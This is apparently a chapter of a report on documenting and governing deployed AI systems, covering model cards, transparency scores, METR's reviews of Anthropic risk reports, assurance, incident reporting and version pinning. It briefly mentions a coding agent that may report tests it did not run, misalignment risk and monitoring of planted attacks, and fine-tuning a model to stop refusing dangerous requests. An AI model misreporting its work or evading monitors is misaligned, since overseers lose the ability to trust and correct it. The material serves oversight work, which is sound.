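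| Setting | Document | Author | Reader | Fact that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat app | System card, with a short guide for app makers | Model provider | The app's maker | Which fixes exist only in the provider's own app |
| Public chat app | Test report | The app's maker | Researchers and regulators | How often members of the public choose the right action after using it |
| Public chat app | Notice on the screen | The app's maker | The person asking | When to stop typing and get medical help |
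| Hospital reply drafts | Instructions for use | The tool's supplier | Nurses and doctors | Which messages they must answer without the tool |
| Hospital reply drafts | Local test report | The hospital | The managers who approve the tool | How many serious errors clinicians miss at their normal speed |
| Hospital reply drafts | Notice in each message | The hospital | Patients | That AI drafted the reply, and how to reach a person |
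| Bank's coding agent | System card, with a short guide for software teams | Model provider | The bank's security team | That the agent may report tests it did not run |
| Bank's coding agent | Record of permissions | The bank's engineers | The engineer on duty and auditors | What the agent can change without approval, and how to stop it |
| Bank's coding agent | Notice after a faulty payment | The bank | Account holders and the people they pay | What went wrong with their money, and how to get it corrected |

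## Checking documentation and revising release conditions

A hospital that has received all the right documents still needs to know whether they are complete, accurate and up to date. Completeness is the easiest to check. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that about 74% had a section on training, but only about 17% covered limitations and 15% covered evaluation. Most cards therefore left out where the model fails, which a deployer needs to know more than how it was built.

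The team also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads of those models tended to rise afterwards, though the correlation was only moderate. This suggests that some people look at cards when choosing a model, but not that the cards help them choose better. The cards are also several years old.

### What the largest developers disclose

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* is named for that fall, but much of the fall came from a change in which companies the index covered. The table gives the scores of the nine companies covered in both 2024 and 2025.

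| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Average | 55 | 49 |

The scores of these nine fell by six points on average, about a third of the overall drop. The rest came from the departure of some open developers and the arrival of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 22. The scorers also changed their questions, so even the six-point fall is uncertain. But the falls at Meta and Mistral are too large to dismiss as an effect of the new questions.

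IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business, but most companies have little reason to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain nothing from a high one, which would explain why five of the largest finished in the middle. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others on questions about how they build their models. Their customers may be part of the reason, since a bank's purchasing department can ask for a document before it signs a contract and someone using a free app can't.

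Companies that cooperate with the scorers also score higher. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports and the index's team prepared the other six. Companies that submitted their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Some of that gap may reflect information that was public but hard to find, which is itself a problem for customers.

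The index measures disclosure, so a company earns the point for publishing a test result even if the test was poor. There is little direct evidence on whether deployers read such documents or make better decisions because of them. Lucaj and colleagues did not test this in their interviews, but a study to test it would be inexpensive. Researchers could give 100 hospital managers the same drafting tool, half with a 300-page system card and half with a two-page guide, then ask whether staff may use the tool for a child and count the correct answers in each group.

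### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Checking a document's accuracy usually requires evidence that the public does not have. Anthropic has let METR, the evaluator that investigated the July break-in, review several of its risk reports, and the reviews show how much an outsider can find.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found basic problems. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

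The August report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act against their operators' intentions) was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

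A customer should treat "low risk" as a finding about the models of July 2026. The finding may not hold for the next model if the risk is low because these models lack a capability, though it might if the risk were low because the safeguards work.

The same review shows that redaction can make readers of a public report too optimistic. METR worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no cuts.

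In November, Anthropic made cuts to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

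Anthropic's reason is serious, since a recipe for faster AI research could make the problem worse. But METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot judge which is right. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that readers should have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but should not have to trust it to make every difficult judgment for them. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July incident, also thinks that companies' current safety claims are too imprecise to verify. An outside reviewer can hardly confirm or refute a claim like "our monitoring is effective", but could check one like "our monitor caught 45 of 50 planted attacks".

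METR reduced the damage by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic could reduce it further by giving a second evaluator the same access, to see whether it reaches the same view, and by publishing the redacted parts once they are too old to help a rival.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. It also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess. Accenture is an odd choice by that standard, because it formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies. It may still do honest work, but its approval should carry less weight than METR's.

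### Third-party assurance

Few hospitals or employers will ever have METR evaluate their AI systems. Kim and colleagues designed a process that an ordinary outside assessor could use on an ordinary AI system. They call it assurance, a term from accounting, and distinguish it from an audit. An audit checks results and looks for violations, usually after launch. Assurance also examines how people produced those results, can start during development, and ends with advice on how to improve the system.

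The assessor uses four tools. A responsibility matrix shows who should do what at each stage, and an interview guide lists questions for each of those people. The assessor then uses a maturity matrix to compare the answers, data and test results with good practice, and a template to write a report with findings and recommendations.

At the hospital, the assessor might read in the document that a clinician checks every draft, ask a nurse how long that takes, and then check the logs. If the nurse says one minute and the logs show eight seconds, the document is wrong, even though everyone involved may believe it. An assessor who saw only the document and the model's test scores would miss the error.

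The evidence for the method is early. The research team itself ran the two trials, on document tagging and housing assistance, and interviewed six experienced practitioners. The trials and interviews gave some support for the method's usefulness and showed that it needs to be flexible and well timed. Nobody has yet shown that systems assessed this way cause less harm, and Kim and colleagues say that showing it would take long, large studies.

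Assessors also have a conflict of interest when the company under assessment chooses and pays them, because a harsh assessor may lose the next contract. Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in a 2013 study of pollution audits at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Assessing AI is harder than measuring pollution, so rechecks would be less decisive, but a regulator or an industry body could copy the random assignment and central payment fairly easily.

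### Quick tests for a reader

A reader without an assessor can still learn a lot from a document in an hour.

- Find the exact version tested and check that it is the one on sale, with the same safeguards.
- Look for a use that the document clearly rules out. If there isn't one, the intended-use statement is probably too vague to help.
- Look for a bad result. A provider that tested a general-purpose model properly will have found some.
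- Pick one important number and look for the sample size, the method and who did the test.
- Check whether the document says what it leaves out, and why.
- Compare its date with the last major update or incident.
- Give it to one of the people it is for, with a real case from last week, and see whether they make the right decision.

The last test is the best because it can reveal when a document is accurate but useless. None of the tests can detect a deliberate false statement if it is well written.

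### When to change the conditions

An accurate document goes out of date when the model, its users or the world changes. The table lists six common triggers, with the usual response to each and the document to correct first.

| Trigger | Usual change in access | Document to update first |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | Narrow access to that ability until testers have measured it | System card |
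| New tools or permissions | Keep the tool's current access, and pilot the new power with a few users | Record of permissions |
| New user group | Leave existing users alone, and widen to the new group after a trial | Intended-use statement |
| Incident | Pause the function involved, and withdraw the system if the cause is unknown and the harm severe | Instructions for use |
| Failed safeguard | Narrow whatever the safeguard protected, or withdraw it if the failure gives attackers a large gain | System card, with a notice to customers |
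| Rival release | Widen if attackers can now get the same ability elsewhere | Risk report |

An AI system can gain new capabilities without a new model, through more computing power per answer or better tools, and signatories to the EU code are expected to update their risk reports for such changes. For the hospital, letting the model send messages itself would be a far bigger change than switching to a slightly better model, because a clinician could no longer stop a bad draft.

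A failed safeguard can also make old documents wrong. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in a safety classifier that it had failed to notice for eleven months. Anthropic then retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Customers and officials had relied on the earlier, lower rating in the meantime. A provider that discovers such a gap should give its dates, so that others can review the decisions they made during it.

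If a rival releases a model that matches one of a model's abilities, that justifies wider access to that ability but not to its other abilities. Better safeguards can also justify wider access, as when Anthropic loosened its biology blocks in August.

After an incident, the hardest choice is whether to pause before anyone knows the cause. Suppose the hospital's tool saves three minutes on each of 333 messages a day, worth about £670 in staff time. A nurse finds a draft with the wrong units, and the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance of a general fault that would do £20,000 of harm a day. The expected harm is £2,000 a day, more than the tool saves, so the hospital should pause it. Once an investigation lowers the estimated chance below about 3%, the hospital should switch the tool back on. Pausing a public model with millions of users costs much more, as the June suspension of Fable showed,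 so its provider should first try to switch off only the faulty part.

### Trying a change on some users first

A comparison group helps a hospital or provider separate the effect of a change from other events that month. If the hospital moves every ward to a new version in December and errors rise, the cause may be the model or a wave of flu that brings in harder messages. If it randomly assigns half of the messages to the old version and half to the new one, the flu affects both halves about equally.

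To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 2% to 3%, the hospital needs to check about 3,800 drafts from each version. The hospital handles 10,000 drafts a month, so the trial would take most of a month. The trial would need more drafts if the hospital assigned each ward to a single version, since clinicians on the same ward tend to write and check in similar ways.

A provider can use the same method to see whether a looser safety classifier interrupts fewer honest users. Misuse is too rare to show up in a small trial, so the provider should hire testers to assess it before the rollout.

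### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices get some future changes approved before they make them. A 2022 law gave it this power. The maker submits a plan with three parts:

- A description of the changes it expects to make.
- A protocol covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how it will release the update.
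- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

For example, a company whose software looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it for new brands of scanner. Its plan would set a minimum detection rate in advance and keep the old version wherever the new one falls short. The company does not need a new application for an update that follows the plan, but it does need one to add tumour detection, because the plan generally has to stay within the device's intended use.

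The main advantage is that the company sets the pass mark before it has spent money on the new version and wants to sell it. The method works less well for a product built on another company's general-purpose model. A device maker can plan its own retraining, but it can't describe in advance what an AI company will change. It could still commit to rejecting any new version that fails a fixed set of tests.

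### When the EU treats a change as something new

Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose. If someone else makes such a change, they become the provider. For a system that keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

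Suppose the maker of a hiring tool planned to retrain it every quarter within set limits on accuracy and differences between groups. A retraining that stays within those limits needs no new assessment. Replacing the underlying model with another company's probably needs one, unless the maker planned for that too.

The test for general-purpose models is based mainly on the amount of computing used. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25, which is far more than almost any fine-tuning uses.

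The computing threshold spares small firms from having to document a large model just because they trained it on some legal vocabulary. But it is a poor guide to risk, because someone can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of that computing and not count as the provider of a new model. A deployer that uses a modified model should therefore ask what changed and test for it, whatever the modification's legal status.

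When the original provider keeps training its own model, the Commission generally treats the result as the same model, and the provider must update the documents but does not have to start again. The EU code also requires a provider to update the risk reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. This helps to catch gradual changes that are each too small to raise concern.

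### Reporting incidents

Some incidents trigger a legal deadline for reporting. The table shows how soon a company must send its first report under the EU code, which covers the most capable models, and under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

| Event | EU code | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
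| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, such as to health or basic rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Signatories to the code must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. California shortens its 15-day limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

These deadlines begin when the company learns of the incident or of its model's part in it, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than a careful one. Regulators could correct this by also asking when evidence first appeared in the company's logs. In OpenAI's case, that was weeks before the July break-in.

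Deployers also need to pass information to the provider. A hospital will usually see an injury first, while the AI company may know only that it received a request. Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must tell the provider immediately about a serious incident. Other deployers should set a deadline in the contract, perhaps 24 hours, and ask the provider to notify them of incidents just as quickly. The reports required by law go to authorities, so without such a clause a second hospital using the same tool may not hear about the fault until it has its own incident.

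### When a hosted model changes or disappears

A deployer tests a whole system, but may control only part of it. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a system's behaviour as the product of its code, data, data definitions, model, instructions and computing environment. An engineer has to restore all of them to reproduce an old result. The hospital can save its own instructions and code, but the model is on the provider's computers.

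Even a small change can break the system. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put extra formatting marks around the code. Software that ran these answers unedited would have stopped working, even though the code itself was not necessarily worse.

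Version pinning prevents most such surprises. The deployer asks for a dated version instead of "the latest", and the provider leaves that version unchanged. The pin normally covers the model but not the safety classifiers around it. Fable, for example, came back in July with a stricter classifier around the same model. A contract should therefore require the provider to announce changes to safeguards as well, no later than the day they take effect.

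Pinned versions also expire. Anthropic's published policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. That is enough for a software team with automated tests, but tight for a hospital that has to run a month-long trial and retrain staff, and too short for a medical device that needs a regulator's approval. Hospitals and device makers should negotiate for six months or a year. Providers can fairly object that each old version takes up expensive chips and keeps its old faults. They could charge for longer support, as software companies do. A hospital that cannot accept any forced change can run an open-weight model itself, but it then has to handle the maintenance.

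Before moving to a new version, the deployer needs a pass mark. Alenezi calls a test statistically sound if it has only a small, stated chance of accepting an unacceptable system. Suppose the hospital wants a serious-error rate below 2%. It checks 1,000 drafts from the new version and accepts the version if at most 12 contain a serious error. A version with a true rate of 2% would pass less than 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would pass about 79% of the time. The hospital could save work by checking only 149 drafts and allowing no errors. That gives almost the same protection against a bad version, but it would reject the version with a 1% rate 78% of the time.

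Notice periods and pass marks don't help if the model becomes unavailable overnight, as Fable did in June. Alenezi recommends building in a simpler fallback, such as fixed rules, stored answers or a more basic model. The hospital could use approved templates for appointments and repeat prescriptions, and have clinicians write the rest.

A second supplier is a better fallback for a system that has to keep running, which may be true of the bank's. The bank has to test the second model as thoroughly as the first and repeat the tests when either changes, which roughly doubles the testing work. It should also check that the two suppliers do not depend on the same underlying model or cloud company, though one government order could still affect both.

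The hospital can estimate how much staff time it would need in an outage without a second supplier. At three minutes a draft, an outage as long as Fable's 19 days would take about 317 hours of clinicians' time. The hospital should know in advance who will work those hours. It should also switch the tool off for a day occasionally to test the plan and make sure newer staff can still answer patients without a draft.
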